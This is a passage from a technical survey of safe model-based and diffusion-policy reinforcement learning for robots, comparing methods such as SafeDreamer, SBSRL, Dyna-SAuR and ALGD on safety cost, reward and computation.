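3. Estimate the safety cost of each sequence over a full run, by multiplying its average predicted cost per step by the length of a run.
4. If enough sequences are below the limit, discard the others and rank these by predicted reward. If too few are, rank all the sequences from lowest to highest predicted safety cost.
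5. Fit a new Gaussian to the best sequences and return to step 2.
6. After six rounds, draw one sequence from the final Gaussian and execute its first action.

This amounts to 500 × 15 × 6 = 45,000 imagined steps per decision. In the experiments, the robot repeated each action for four environment steps, so a run of 1,000 steps needed 250 decisions and about 11 million imagined steps. That is nearly as many as LAMBDA imagines per run during training, but SafeDreamer's planner also has to imagine this many on every run after training. A graphics processor can simulate the 500 sequences in parallel, but it has to compute the 15 steps and six rounds one after another.

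The background variant trains a policy on 15-step sequences imagined by the world model. After training, each decision takes one update of the latent state and one pass through the policy network. Huang and colleagues don't report how long either variant takes per action, so the step counts are the best available guide to the difference in speed.

The planner can also miss dangers more than 15 steps ahead, so a third variant adds a cost critic to the planner, with a moving multiplier. Huang and colleagues also tested a planner that used the exact simulator instead of a learned model and had no critic. It still struggled to stay safe on a button-pressing task with moving obstacles, so an accurate model doesn't make up for a plan that is too short.

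They set the safety limit at 2 unsafe steps per run, far below the usual 25. This allows the planner a total predicted safety cost of only 0.03 over 15 steps. A limit of zero didn't work with camera images because the cost predictor gives small positive values even in safe states, so the planner would have rejected every sequence.

After two million steps on five camera-based tasks, the background variant earned about as much reward as LAMBDA with 94.3% less safety cost. In a racing game where skidding was unsafe, it averaged 0.04 unsafe steps per run, while DreamerV3, which ignores safety, averaged 580. The variant's reward was less than 2% lower. On a harder racetrack with barriers, the variant cut safety cost from 56.4 to 0.4 but earned 21% less reward.

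Planning at every action isn't always better, even when there is time for it. On the task with moving obstacles, the planner earned more reward than the background policy. On a box-pushing task, the background policy learned to wedge the robot's head into a gap in the box and push it quickly, but the planners struggled to find this trick in the few action sequences they tried.

Safe-SLAC, published by Hogewind and colleagues in 2022, uses a learned model to turn camera images into latent states. A Lagrangian agent learns from those states without planning or training on imagined experience. Huang and colleagues report that Safe-SLAC matches LAMBDA on camera-based tasks, but that its safety cost stops falling at a level well above SafeDreamer's.

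Other tests of SafeDreamer suggest that safety depends on how much detail the model retains. SafeDreamer's safety cost no longer fell when its model wasn't trained to reconstruct images. A larger latent state reduced safety cost, as did giving unsafe steps more weight when training the cost predictor.

### A second world model for training

A simulator contains the exact position of every obstacle, including those hidden from the robot's camera. *PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this privileged information during training. One world model learns from camera images and another from the simulator's exact values, such as the robot's velocity and the positions of hazards. The critics and the reward and cost predictors use both models, but the policy uses only the camera model. Training also pulls the camera model's latent states toward states that include the privileged information.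 After training, the robot runs without the second model, so it adds no computation in service.

They trained six methods for two million iterations on each of five tasks, using one Nvidia A100 graphics processor. The averages below come from the individual task times. The published average for Safe-SLAC, 17.7 hours, doesn't match those times and is probably a mistake.

| Method | Average training time, hours | Range across tasks, hours |
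|---|---|---|
| Safe-SLAC | 22.2 | 18.3–31.4 |
| SafeDreamer | 27.5 | 23.5–29.6 |
| Informed-Dreamer | 29.2 | 25.8–31.6 |
| LAMBDA | 32.9 | 28.4–36.7 |
| PIGDreamer | 33.7 | 29.4–36.0 |
| Scaffolder | 48.0 | 43.9–51.0 |

Training with the second world model took 22.4% longer than training SafeDreamer. Informed-Dreamer and Scaffolder also use privileged information, and here both are combined with a safety multiplier. Informed-Dreamer only trains its model to predict the extra information, while Scaffolder adds several components, including a separate policy for exploration. These training times can be compared with one another but not with LAMBDA's original 18 hours, which came from different hardware and settings.

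On three harder tasks with ant-like and humanoid robots, PIGDreamer took 28% longer to train than SafeDreamer. Its average reward was 10.7, compared with 4.5 for SafeDreamer, though nearly two thirds of the gain came from one task. Its safety cost was similar but slightly higher, at 4.6 compared with 4.2.

The results on the five original tasks are harder to judge. PIGDreamer generally earned more reward than SafeDreamer with a safety cost close to zero, but it gained nothing on the button-pressing task. For one Car task with a safety cost limit of 2, its published safety cost is 0.4 in one comparison, 0.9 in another and 4.2 in a third.

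Huang, Wang and colleagues also argue that an agent without privileged information will underestimate future danger. They prove that the best value an agent can achieve knowing the exact state is at least as high as the best it can achieve from observations alone, then apply the same inequality to safety cost. But the proof assumes that the agent maximises the value in question, which is true of reward but not of safety cost. The proof therefore doesn't show that the agent will underestimate danger, though hidden obstacles may well cause it to.

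### Switching between a plan and a policy

*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) introduces SPOWL, which plans only three steps ahead and uses its critics to estimate everything after that.

SPOWL also replaces the planner's fixed safety limit with a comparison against its own policy. A fixed limit is hard to set because the cost critic predicts high costs for almost everything early in training. A strict limit stops the agent from exploring at that stage, and a loose one allows many violations later. SPOWL first simulates its policy and records the average predicted reward and safety cost. It then considers only plans that are at least as good on both. Before acting, it follows the plan only if the critics' estimates for the plan's first action are no worse than those for the policy's action on either measure. In the experiments,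 more than 60% of actions came from plans.

After five million steps, SPOWL earned more reward than SafeDreamer on all seven tasks tested, including Doggo, where it scored 19.0 and SafeDreamer scored 1.1. SafeDreamer had lower safety cost on five of the seven tasks, but it hardly learned several of those five. SafeDreamer also had fewer violations during training on five tasks. All the agents received numerical sensor readings, whereas most of SafeDreamer's published results use camera images, so the comparison may understate what SafeDreamer can do.

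The two projects' results differ on whether a model should learn to reconstruct its observations. SafeDreamer needed reconstruction to become safe, but adding it to SPOWL reduced reward without improving safety. One possible reason is that an image contains many details that a model can lose, while SPOWL's sensor readings already list the distances to obstacles.

Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that SPOWL needs more computation than model-free methods and can still violate the safety limit early in training. They set it to plan three steps ahead partly because planning time grows steeply with the number of steps.

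### Closed-form action projection

An agent doesn't need a learned model to limit a dangerous force when engineers know exactly how its actions produce that force. *Closed-Form Action Projection for Constrained World Model Planning in Robotics* (Bagci, Bi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a simulated robot arm that inserts pegs, meshes gears and threads nuts. A world model plans each movement from depth images, and a separate layer called CAP then corrects the planned action to limit the contact force.

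The arm's controller behaves like a spring pulling the hand toward a target position, and the action sets the target. In each direction, the force the controller commands is

W = c + m a,

where a is the action. The number c depends on the arm's current position, its speed and its previous action, and m, which is positive, is how strongly the new action changes the force. Keeping W between −b and b requires

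(−b − c)/m ≤ a ≤ (b − c)/m.

Suppose c = 2, m = 4 and b = 3. The action must then lie between −1.25 and 0.25. If the planner proposes 0.8, CAP reduces it to 0.25, which gives a force of exactly 3. CAP computes similar ranges to limit the arm's speed near a surface and to keep the force formula valid, then moves the action to the nearest value that satisfies them all. This calculation takes only a few arithmetic operations, which is what "closed-form" means here.

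CAP adds almost no computation to planning. Correcting 128 actions at once takes less than 0.4 milliseconds, and the robot acts every 67 milliseconds. A full test of 640 peg insertions took 848 seconds with CAP and 858 without it. However, CAP doesn't noticeably reduce the computation needed for planning, because the planner still searches through imagined futures before every action.

With a force limit of 5 newtons, the planner with CAP completed between 89% and 98% of attempts on the three tasks without exceeding the limit. A similar planner trained without CAP completed at least 95% of attempts but stayed within the limit on fewer than 1%.

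The agent had to train with CAP to get the full benefit. When Bagci and colleagues added it only after training, 55% of gear attempts succeeded within the limit, compared with 93% for agents that had trained with it. For nuts, the figures were 48% and 90%. An agent that trains with CAP stores each proposed action with the result of the corrected one, so its world model learns what happens after the correction. CAP changed the arm's movement in at least 94% of decisions, so a model that didn't account for the corrections would usually predict the wrong movement.

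Errors in the world model can't loosen CAP's limit, because CAP doesn't use the model's predictions. But it does need accurate information from the controller. When it used standard values for the controller's settings instead of the current ones, success within the limit fell to 32% for pegs and 15% for gears. CAP also limits the calculated force, which can differ from the force at the wrist, so the designers kept a safety margin, 0.78 newtons for pegs, which they measured in separate runs. Some of those runs had CAP switched off, and on a physical robot they could involve excessive force.

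## Uncertain dynamics models: staying safe while learning

CAP can limit contact forces from the first run because it uses an exact formula, which an agent that has to learn its dynamics doesn't have. Repeated tests can show whether a finished policy is safe, but during training the agent has to judge each new policy before running it. It also can't improve without trying policies that differ from those it has already run.

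Suppose a robot has driven only on dry floor, and its model predicts that it will stop within 20 centimetres on a wet patch. If the true distance is 60 centimetres, the robot may hit something. A model that gave a range of 10 to 80 centimetres would allow the robot to slow down in time. Safety during training therefore depends on a model that measures its epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. Random effects such as wheel slip also make outcomes uncertain, but more data won't remove that uncertainty.

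### Gaussian processes and ensembles

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. The designer starts with a prior mean μ(z), which is a first guess at what happens after the state-action pair z. The designer also chooses a kernel k(z, z′), which sets how much an observation at z′ reveals about z. After n recorded steps, the prediction at z has

mean = μ(z) + kᵀ (K + σ_w² I)⁻¹ (y − m) and

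variance = k(z, z) − kᵀ (K + σ_w² I)⁻¹ k.

On its own, k is the list of kernel values between z and each recorded pair, and K is the table of kernel values between all the recorded pairs. The list y contains the recorded outcomes, m contains the prior guesses for them, σ_w² is the variance of the noise, and I is the identity matrix. Each state variable has its own Gaussian process.

For example, suppose the data contain one record, with an outcome of 2, the prior mean is 0, k(z, z) is 1 and the noise variance is 0.01. At a nearby point with a kernel value of 0.9, the predicted mean is 1.78 and the variance is 0.20. At a distant point with a kernel value of 0.1, the mean is 0.20 and the variance is 0.99, almost the same as with no data.

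The computation for exact fitting grows with the cube of n, as it does for the kernel ridge regression that Brogat-Motte and colleagues used. This soon becomes a problem, because a robot taking ten steps a second records 10,000 steps in 17 minutes.

A Gaussian process can guarantee that, with high probability, the true dynamics lie everywhere within β standard deviations of the mean, where β comes from a formula. This requires a suitable kernel and a known bound B on the difference between the true dynamics and the prior mean, measured by a norm that is large for functions that are big or change abruptly. If either is wrong, the guarantee no longer applies. A foot striking the ground, for instance, changes a robot's motion too suddenly for the usual smooth kernels.

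An ensemble of dynamics models, like CAL's group of cost critics, consists of several neural networks that learn from the same data, and their disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty. Training computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of networks, and ensembles can handle far more data and more state variables than exact Gaussian processes. But the networks can all share an error, as LAMBDA's five draws can, so their disagreement provides no guarantee. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), an overview of the field, lists probabilistic constraint satisfaction among the guarantees that Gaussian processes can support. For model-based reinforcement learning, it lists safety that comes from additional components, such as safety filters.

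### Requiring safety in every sampled model

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, introduce SBSRL, which tests each policy in many plausible versions of the dynamics before running it. LAMBDA does something similar with five draws from one network, but without a guarantee. SBSRL works as follows:

1. Draw M dynamics functions from the Gaussian process prior.
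2. Before each run, clip every function so that it stays inside the current confidence band.
3. Find the policies whose expected safety cost is below a slightly tightened limit in all M functions, and which would also collect enough information.
4. Run the one with the highest expected reward under the mean model, then update the Gaussian process with the new data.
5. When no safe policy would collect enough information, stop exploring and return the safe policy with the highest expected reward.

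SBSRL requires a policy to gather enough information, measured by summing the model's uncertainty along the predicted path. The greedy policy, which maximizes reward, often meets this requirement already. When it doesn't, the agent has to choose a more informative policy. Many other methods add an uncertainty bonus to the reward, which requires the designer to decide how much information is worth in units of reward.

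The most important assumption is that the designer already has a safe policy. Its expected safety cost must be below the limit by some margin Δ under every dynamics function that the prior allows. Without any prior knowledge, no method could certify even the first run as safe. Vignola and colleagues suggest that earlier recordings or a simulator could provide the prior model and this policy. They also assume Gaussian noise, a known bound B, and smooth prior means and kernels.

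Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy that SBSRL uses during training has an expected safety cost within the limit. Individual runs can still exceed the limit, as in any CMDP. The final policy is close to the best one that the agent can reach through a continuous series of safe policies. A robot that starts by passing an obstacle on the left may therefore never learn a better route on the right if every gradual change between the two routes involves unsafe policies.

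### How many samples the guarantee needs

The guarantee requires at least one of the M functions to be within ζ of the true dynamics for every state and action. For one state variable, a random draw is this close with probability at least exp(−(B²/2 + φ(ζ))). The small-ball exponent φ(ζ) is defined so that a draw centred on zero stays within ζ of zero everywhere with probability exp(−φ(ζ)). The term B²/2 allows for the true dynamics differing from the prior mean.

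With d_x state variables, all of them have to be close at once, so the probability for one draw is at least

p = exp(−d_x (B²/2 + φ(ζ))).

The chance that all M draws miss is at most (1 − p)^M. Setting this to δ or less gives

M ≥ log δ / log(1 − exp(−d_x (B²/2 + φ(ζ)))).

For example, let δ = 0.05, B = 1 and φ = 2. With two state variables, p is 0.0067 and the agent needs about 440 samples. With four state variables, it needs about 66,000, and with six, about 10 million.

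Even these values are generous, because φ grows as ζ shrinks and ζ usually has to be very small. SBSRL tightens the safety limit by

ζ √d_x T² C_max / σ_w,

where T is the length of a run, C_max is the highest safety cost per step and σ_w is the standard deviation of the noise. This has to be smaller than the starting policy's margin Δ. Suppose a run lasts 100 steps, C_max is 1, σ_w is 0.1, Δ is 10 and there are two state variables. Then ζ must be below 0.00007. A random function would rarely stay that close to the truth everywhere, so the required number of samples would be far higher than 440.

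Vignola and colleagues used 30 samples in their experiments with Gaussian processes. With the illustrative values, the formula guarantees only an 18% chance that one of 30 samples is close enough in two dimensions, and a 0.14% chance in four. They describe the bound as a conservative worst case and report that far fewer samples than it requires are enough in practice. That may well be right, but the evidence is experimental, since the proof doesn't show that 30 samples are enough.

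The main experiments differ from the theory in two other ways. They draw a new error at every simulated step, whereas the proof uses one function for the whole run, and they enforce the safety limit with fixed penalties rather than as a strict constraint. In a separate test, a version that kept the same 30 functions throughout training also had no violations.

### SBSRL in simulation and on a race car

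On two simulated tasks, pendulum swing-up and cart-pole swing-up, SBSRL stayed within its safety limit in every episode across five random seeds and came close to the best possible reward. A version that checked safety only in the mean model exceeded the limit on both tasks. Each experiment took less than 90 minutes on one Nvidia RTX 4090 GPU.

For larger problems, Vignola and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of five networks. The guarantee doesn't carry over, because nothing ensures that one of the five is close to the true dynamics. Still, this version stayed within the limit throughout training on five benchmark tasks, including a humanoid and a four-legged robot, with 25 runs per task. Each run took less than an hour and a half. However, the runs started from recorded data, and the policy that collected those data may have been unsafe.

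The ensemble version of SBSRL also learned to drive a remote-controlled race car to a goal behind a stack of tyres. The car receives 60 commands a second, and its sensors and motors respond with a delay, so the model's input must include recent history as well as the current state, 45 numbers in all. A safe but mediocre policy first collected 25,000 steps, about seven minutes of driving. Over the next 75 runs, SBSRL earned more reward than this starting policy and kept its safety cost, the energy lost in collisions, within a limit that allowed light contact with the tyres. A version that used only the average of the cost critics had higher safety costs during training. The experiment used three seeds.

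### ActSafe: explore first, then earn reward

The earlier *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with LAMBDA and SBSRL, separates exploration from earning reward. For a fixed number of episodes, the agent ignores the task and chooses the safe policy that would visit the states where the model is most uncertain. The new data shrink the model's uncertainty, so the agent can recognise more policies as safe. It starts to maximise reward only after these episodes.

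This order matters because the best policy may lie outside the set the agent can at first recognise as safe. An agent that only follows reward may never collect the data needed to extend this set towards that policy.

ActSafe also starts from policies known to be safe, and its theoretical version guarantees safety during training. That version must compute the worst safety cost over every dynamics function in the confidence band, which is very hard, so the practical version uses an approximation. SBSRL considers only a finite list of functions instead, but the list needed for its guarantee can be impractically long.

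On the pendulum and cart-pole tasks, ActSafe had no safety cost during ten episodes of exploration, while a version that used only the mean model was unsafe. ActSafe's final reward was lower, which As and colleagues attribute to its pessimism. On three Safety Gym tasks with camera images, it earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA and had much lower safety costs during training.

The camera-based agents first collected data for 200,000 steps without any safety requirement. These steps made up less than 5% of all the data, and As et al. compare them to a supervised period in a controlled setting. A robot taking ten steps a second would still drive for more than five hours without protection from the method.

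On the pendulum, Vignola and colleagues compared SBSRL with two versions of ActSafe, one that explored for three episodes and one for five. SBSRL reached a good policy sooner because it could pursue reward whenever doing so was informative enough. The information threshold still needs tuning. If it is too high, no safe policy can meet it, and SBSRL soon becomes purely greedy. If it is very low, learning takes more episodes.

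### Dyna-SAuR: a safety filter trained inside the model

A safety filter corrects a policy's actions, as CAP does, by replacing any unsafe one with the nearest action it considers safe. Engineers traditionally derive filters from equations of motion, which is difficult for a robot with many joints. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, train one by reinforcement learning instead. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, never runs the filter's training in the real environment, where mistakes could do harm. It repeats four steps:

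1. Train an ensemble of seven networks on all the data collected so far.
2. Train the filter inside this model, against both the current policy and random actions.
3. Train the policy on real and imagined steps, with the filter correcting every action.
4. Add the new real data, 40,000 steps each time, and start again.

The filter receives a reward of 1 for each imagined step that is both safe and certain, with the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty below a threshold. If the robot fails or enters an uncertain region, the run ends and the filter receives −100. The filter therefore learns to turn the robot back before the model becomes unreliable, much as a density limit keeps a robot in familiar states. As data accumulate, the certain region grows and the filter allows more actions.

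For an action between −1 and 1, the filter outputs a single number u. Its sign shows which side of the range is allowed, and its size shows what fraction of the range is forbidden. With u = 0.75, only actions of at least 0.5 are allowed, so a proposed action of 0.2 becomes 0.5. With u = 0.1, any action of at least −0.8 is allowed. Training adds a small penalty for large values of u, because the filter could otherwise stay safe by forbidding almost everything. For actions with several components, the filter splits the range with a flat boundary in the same way.

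An earlier method, DH-RL, learns the direction and position of the boundary separately, so many different outputs describe the same boundary. When Eisele and colleagues replaced Dyna-SAuR's compact output with this one, Dyna-SAuR couldn't learn a reliable filter.

Dyna-SAuR was tested on two simulated tasks. In CartPole, a cart has to reach a goal near the end of its track without dropping the pole. In Walker, a two-legged robot with 17 state variables has to walk without falling or jumping too high. Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than PPO-Lagrangian, DH-RL and Infoprop-Dyna, a model-based method with no safety mechanism. On CartPole, each of its ten runs had at most one failure.

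These counts leave out the initial data, which took 30,000 steps to collect for CartPole and 4 million for Walker. The controllers that collected the data had no safety constraints, and every second action was random. PPO-Lagrangian and DH-RL got the same number of uncounted steps, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but it doesn't show how many failures Dyna-SAuR needs in total. A physical robot taking ten steps a second would need more than four and a half days to take 4 million steps. Walker needs so many because the model has to be accurate across large parts of a six-dimensional action space.

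### The computation behind Dyna-SAuR

Dyna-SAuR trains the filter and the policy from scratch in every round to avoid getting stuck with solutions that suited the earlier data. Training one filter takes about 40 minutes for CartPole and seven hours for Walker. The table gives the time for a complete run on one Nvidia H100 graphics processor.

| Method | CartPole, hours | Walker, hours |
|---|---|---|
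| Dyna-SAuR | 8 | 24 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 26 |
| DH-RL | 7 | 10 |
| Infoprop-Dyna | 14 | 17 |

Dyna-SAuR was therefore not always slower than simpler methods. But these timings, like those for SafeOR-Gym, cover whole runs, not the time each method took to reach a given reward. They also include simulated environment steps, which take very little time. A physical Walker taking ten steps a second would finish its 40,000 steps in 67 minutes, then wait seven hours for a new filter. Eisele and colleagues suggest reusing earlier filters and policies to save computation.

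The final Dyna-SAuR experiments took 1,280 GPU-hours, but the whole project, including development and the other methods, took 9,791. Adapting the method to a new robot may require repeating some of that development work.

### Conformal safety margins

Conformal prediction turns a model's past errors into a safety margin, so the model doesn't have to produce uncertainty estimates. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a filter called SafeCARL. The designer supplies a rough physical model, and the agent learns a correction to it using 100 fixed features. Solving for the feature weights takes the same amount of computation however much data the agent has collected, whereas fitting an exact Gaussian process takes more as the data grows.

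Let b(s) be positive when state s is safe. The filter chooses the action closest to the planner's proposal for which

b(s′) ≥ (1 − κ) b(s) + S,

where s′ is the predicted next state. With κ = 0.7, as in the experiments, b can lose at most 70% of its value in one step. The margin S comes from earlier differences between the predicted and actual values of this safety condition. For a 2% error rate, S is roughly the value that 98% of past errors stay below. If b(s) is 1 and S is 0.1, the predicted b(s′) must be at least 0.4. Even if the prediction is too high by 0.1, the true value is still 0.3.

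Ordinary conformal prediction assumes that old and new errors come from the same distribution, which fails when the policy and the model keep changing. The adaptive version widens the margin after an error larger than S and narrows it slightly after each smaller one. It takes 49 smaller errors to undo the adjustment from one larger error, so in the long run about 2% of errors exceed S. The adaptive rule controls only this long-run average, so large errors could still cluster in an unfamiliar region, but Zhou and colleagues treat the result as a 98% guarantee at every step.

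With the margin S, SafeCARL stayed safe throughout training in all 100 simulated cart-pole experiments and in 98 of 100 simulated experiments with a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. Without the margin, it stayed safe in only 19 of the cart-pole experiments and none of the quadrotor experiments. Most of the violations the margin prevented were small. On the cart-pole task, the lowest value of b without the margin averaged −0.013, on a scale where 1 is the safest state.

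Correcting an action took about 0.4 milliseconds, compared with 2.5 to 3.3 for a version whose learned correction didn't depend linearly on the action. These times exclude the planner, which simulates 500 sequences of 30 or 50 steps. SafeCARL also needs the rough physical model, whereas Dyna-SAuR needs only initial data and a definition of failure. Zhou and colleagues have not yet tested it on a physical robot.

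### Does caution slow learning?

In these experiments, caution usually reduced reward. ActSafe earned less with pessimism than without it, and larger ensembles in SBSRL kept the agent further from the safety limit but slightly lowered its reward. Dyna-SAuR earned more on CartPole than the other safe methods, PPO-Lagrangian and DH-RL, but those methods don't learn a model of the dynamics, so the result doesn't show that caution helped. Infoprop-Dyna, which Dyna-SAuR builds on, is a closer comparison, and it earned more than Dyna-SAuR on both tasks.

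Caution can also stop the agent from collecting the data it needs. On Walker, Dyna-SAuR's reward soon stopped improving, and Eisele and colleagues suspect that the region where predictions are certain grows too slowly with many state variables. Deliberate exploration can help. In Safety Gym tasks with rare rewards, ActSafe earned much more reward than a version that only pursued reward, and it exceeded the safety limit only once.

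On a physical robot, avoiding failures can save time even if learning takes more steps. Suppose a run lasts 100 seconds and a reckless agent needs 200 runs, 60 of which end in a crash that takes ten minutes to repair. Its training takes 15.6 hours, including repairs. A cautious agent that needs twice as many runs but never crashes finishes in 11.1 hours. With these numbers, caution saves time whenever a repair takes longer than about five and a half minutes.

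## Diffusion and flow models as policies

A safety filter removes unsafe actions, but the policy still has to choose among the rest. In most of the methods described so far, the policy outputs a single Gaussian, which has only one peak. A diffusion model or a normalizing flow can replace the Gaussian and represent more complicated distributions over actions. A diffusion policy takes more computation per action than a Gaussian one, but a flow used in place of an optimisation step can take less computation than that step.

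### Safe actions in separate groups

Suppose a robot is driving straight at a pillar, and its action is a steering command between −1 (hard left) and 1 (hard right). The robot hits the pillar if the command is between −0.4 and 0.4, so the safe commands form two separate groups. If a Gaussian policy is centered between them, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, 58% of its commands lead to a collision.

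A Gaussian policy can avoid this by putting its peak on one side. With a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.15, fewer than 1% of its commands hit the pillar. But if the left route turns out to be shorter, training has to move the peak across the gap, and most commands are unsafe on the way. Gaussian policies therefore tend to converge on the first good option that training reaches. *Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists single-peaked policies among the main limitations of deep reinforcement learning.

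A finished policy often needs only one good route, so representing several is mainly useful during learning. Li and colleagues' Safe Score Matching (SSM) trains a diffusion policy that can represent several routes. On a simulated quadrotor task, the policy flew to the left or the right of the obstacles from almost the same starting point.

Another experiment compared diffusion and Gaussian policies under the same kind of average safety limit, on a task where a car drives to goals among hazards. With a limit of 5, the diffusion policy earned a reward of 36.3 with a safety cost of 1.6, while the Gaussian policy earned 30.9 with a cost of 8.3. The two agents also used different training methods, so the policy type may not explain the whole difference.

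### From noise to an action

A diffusion policy starts with a random action a_K and refines it in K steps:

a_{k−1} = a_k + η_k φ(s, a_k, k) + √η_k ε.

Here s is the state, η_k sets the size of the step, ε is fresh random noise and φ is a neural network that estimates the score, the direction in which the log density of the action rises fastest. In the pillar example, the score points to the right when the command is 0.1 and to the left when it is −0.1, so some random starting actions end up as right turns and others as left turns. The K steps must run in sequence because each uses the result of the one before. SSM and ALGD, a related method, both use K = 5.

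To improve the policy, the agent adjusts φ so that the final actions have higher predicted reward. The direct way is to backpropagate the critic's gradient from the final action through all K steps. This requires storing the intermediate results of every step and making K backward passes. The gradient also contains a product of K terms, so errors can grow from step to step, and the random noise makes the gradient vary a lot between samples.

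Score matching avoids this by giving the network a target at each step. Suppose the policy should choose actions with a density proportional to exp(αQ(s, a)), where Q is the critic's prediction and α sets how strongly the policy favours high values. Then

log π(a|s) = α Q(s, a) − log Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since Z(s) doesn't depend on the action, it disappears from the gradient:

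∇_a log π(a|s) = α ∇_a Q(s, a).

The agent therefore trains φ to match the critic's gradient directly. For each update, it adds noise to a stored action and calculates the gradient at the noisy action. This requires one backward pass through φ instead of K passes. Psenka and colleagues introduced this technique, called Q-score matching, for agents that maximize reward alone.

The target is exact only for an action without noise. At earlier denoising steps, the correct score is a weighted average over the clean actions that could have produced the noisy one. SSM's basic version uses the inexact target anyway, whereas ALGD estimates the average from random samples.

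### ALGD and the unstable Lagrangian

Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, first tried combining score matching with the ordinary Lagrangian. They gave each action an energy,

L(s, a) = −Q_r(s, a) + λ (Q_c(s, a) − d),

where Q_r and Q_c are the reward and cost critics, λ is the multiplier and d is the safety limit. The policy's density is proportional to exp(−L/β), so actions with low energy are more likely, and β sets how strong this preference is.

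Training was unstable. Early on, the critics' predictions change erratically from one action to the next, so the score does too. The multiplier λ also starts small, which lets the policy keep choosing actions with high reward and high safety cost. When λ changes, the whole distribution of actions shifts. In the experiments, λ oscillated and the policy kept exceeding its safety limit. These problems are common in Lagrangian training, and making the policy more flexible didn't solve them.

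ALGD, short for augmented Lagrangian-guided diffusion, adds a quadratic term:

L_A(s, a) = L(s, a) + (ρ/2)(Q_c(s, a) − d)².

This form applies when λ + ρ(Q_c − d) is positive. Otherwise the penalty is constant, and the score depends only on reward. Like CAL's correction for Gaussian policies, the extra term strengthens the penalty as soon as the predicted safety cost exceeds the limit, before λ changes.

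The quadratic term also makes the energy smoother near the limit. For an action with one component, it adds

ρ (Q_c′)² + ρ (Q_c − d) Q_c″

to the energy's second derivative, where the primes are derivatives with respect to the action. Close to the limit, Q_c − d is almost zero, which leaves only the squared part, and this is never negative. The energy therefore curves upward like the side of a bowl, and the denoising steps lead more steadily toward safe actions. Values of ρ between 0.5 and 2 worked best. Smaller values left training unstable, and much larger ones concentrated the policy on so few actions that it explored poorly.

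A diffusion policy gives some probability to actions other than the best one, and the extra term makes those above the limit less likely. Cheng and colleagues state that the term leaves the optimal distribution of actions unchanged, but that is true only of the energy at a single best action that meets the constraint, where the term is zero. With β = 1 and ρ = 1, the term makes an action 4 above the limit about 3,000 times less likely relative to one exactly at the limit. Some of ALGD's safety may therefore come from aiming at a more cautious policy, as well as from steadier training.

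In tests on Safety Gym and locomotion tasks with ten random seeds, ALGD stayed within the limit on every task and earned competitive rewards.

### Parallel samples and the time they take

To estimate the score at a noisy action, ALGD draws N possible clean actions a_i around it and calculates

φ ≈ −(1/β) Σ w_i ∇_a L_A(s, a_i), with w_i = exp(−L_A(s, a_i)/β) / Σ_j exp(−L_A(s, a_j)/β).

Actions with lower energy get more weight. With β = 1, for example, two samples with energies of 1 and 3 have weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Larger values of N make the estimate more accurate, and they also raised reward and lowered safety cost on the two tasks where Cheng and colleagues varied N.

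Raising N from 2 to 16 increased GPU time from 5.3 to 5.9 milliseconds on PointPush1, a box-pushing task, and from 4.6 to 5.0 on PointButton2. The published table labels these figures only as GPU time, but they are most likely times for one training update, because ALGD uses the N samples only to train φ and a similar table for the number of cost critics gives times per step.

With batches of 256 records, going from 2 to 16 samples per record raises the number of actions each critic evaluates from 512 to 4,096. A graphics processor evaluates them in parallel, and with networks this small, much of its capacity would otherwise be idle. Most of the time goes into starting each operation and running the network's layers in order, which takes about as long for 4,096 actions as for 512. Once the processor is fully occupied, further samples would take proportionally more time.

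ALGD is still slow despite the small increase, because even an update with few samples takes a long time. In a separate comparison, training on Safety Gym took 28.6 seconds with ALGD and 11.2 with CAL, and training on locomotion tasks took 67.4 and 25.8 seconds. These times are too short for complete training runs, so only the ratio is informative. ALGD took about 2.6 times as long as CAL in both cases.

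After training, ALGD no longer needs the N samples but still needs the five denoising steps. Its test runs took 69% longer than CAL's on Safety Gym and about the same time on locomotion tasks.

### Safe Score Matching

SSM requires safety at every step instead of on average, so it has no multiplier that can oscillate. Its safety critic, Q_h(s, a), predicts the worst value of h that will follow an action, where h is positive in unsafe states. The training target is

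(1 − γ) h(s) + γ max(h(s), V(s′)),

where V(s′) is the lowest value of Q_h that any action can achieve in the next state. Suppose γ = 0.999, the robot is safe now with h = −0.5, but the best it can do from the next state still leads to h = 0.2. The target is then 0.199, so the critic learns that the action is unsafe before anything has gone wrong.

SSM pursues reward where it can stay safe and limits the worst violation elsewhere, so its score target has two main branches:

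- If V(s) ≤ 0 and Q_h(s, a) ≤ 0, the target is α ∇_a Q_r(s, a), which leads toward higher reward.
- If V(s) > 0, the target is −β ∇_a Q_h(s, a), which leads toward a less severe violation.

If the robot can stay safe but the action under consideration would prevent it, the software also steers toward lower Q_h.

Finding V(s) exactly would mean searching every possible action. SSM instead runs its five-step sampler once, makes K − 1 random variations of the result, and takes the lowest Q_h among these K candidates (K here is the number of candidates). With a fixed critic this estimate is cautious, because a small set of candidates may miss a safe action but can't give a value below the true minimum. SSM needs these candidates only in training, and afterwards it runs the sampler once per action.

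### Ranking by samples and ranking by time

Li and colleagues compared SSM with CAL and two methods that also limit the worst future violation, RAC and RESPO. RAC and CAL are off-policy, and RESPO is on-policy. In the Quad3D task, a simulated quadrotor with nine state variables has to settle at a target.

| Method | Environment steps | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| CAL | 0.5 million | At least 2.5 hours |
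| SSM | 1 million | About 1 hour |
| RAC | 4 million | At least 2.5 hours |
| RESPO | 6 million | About 2.5 hours |

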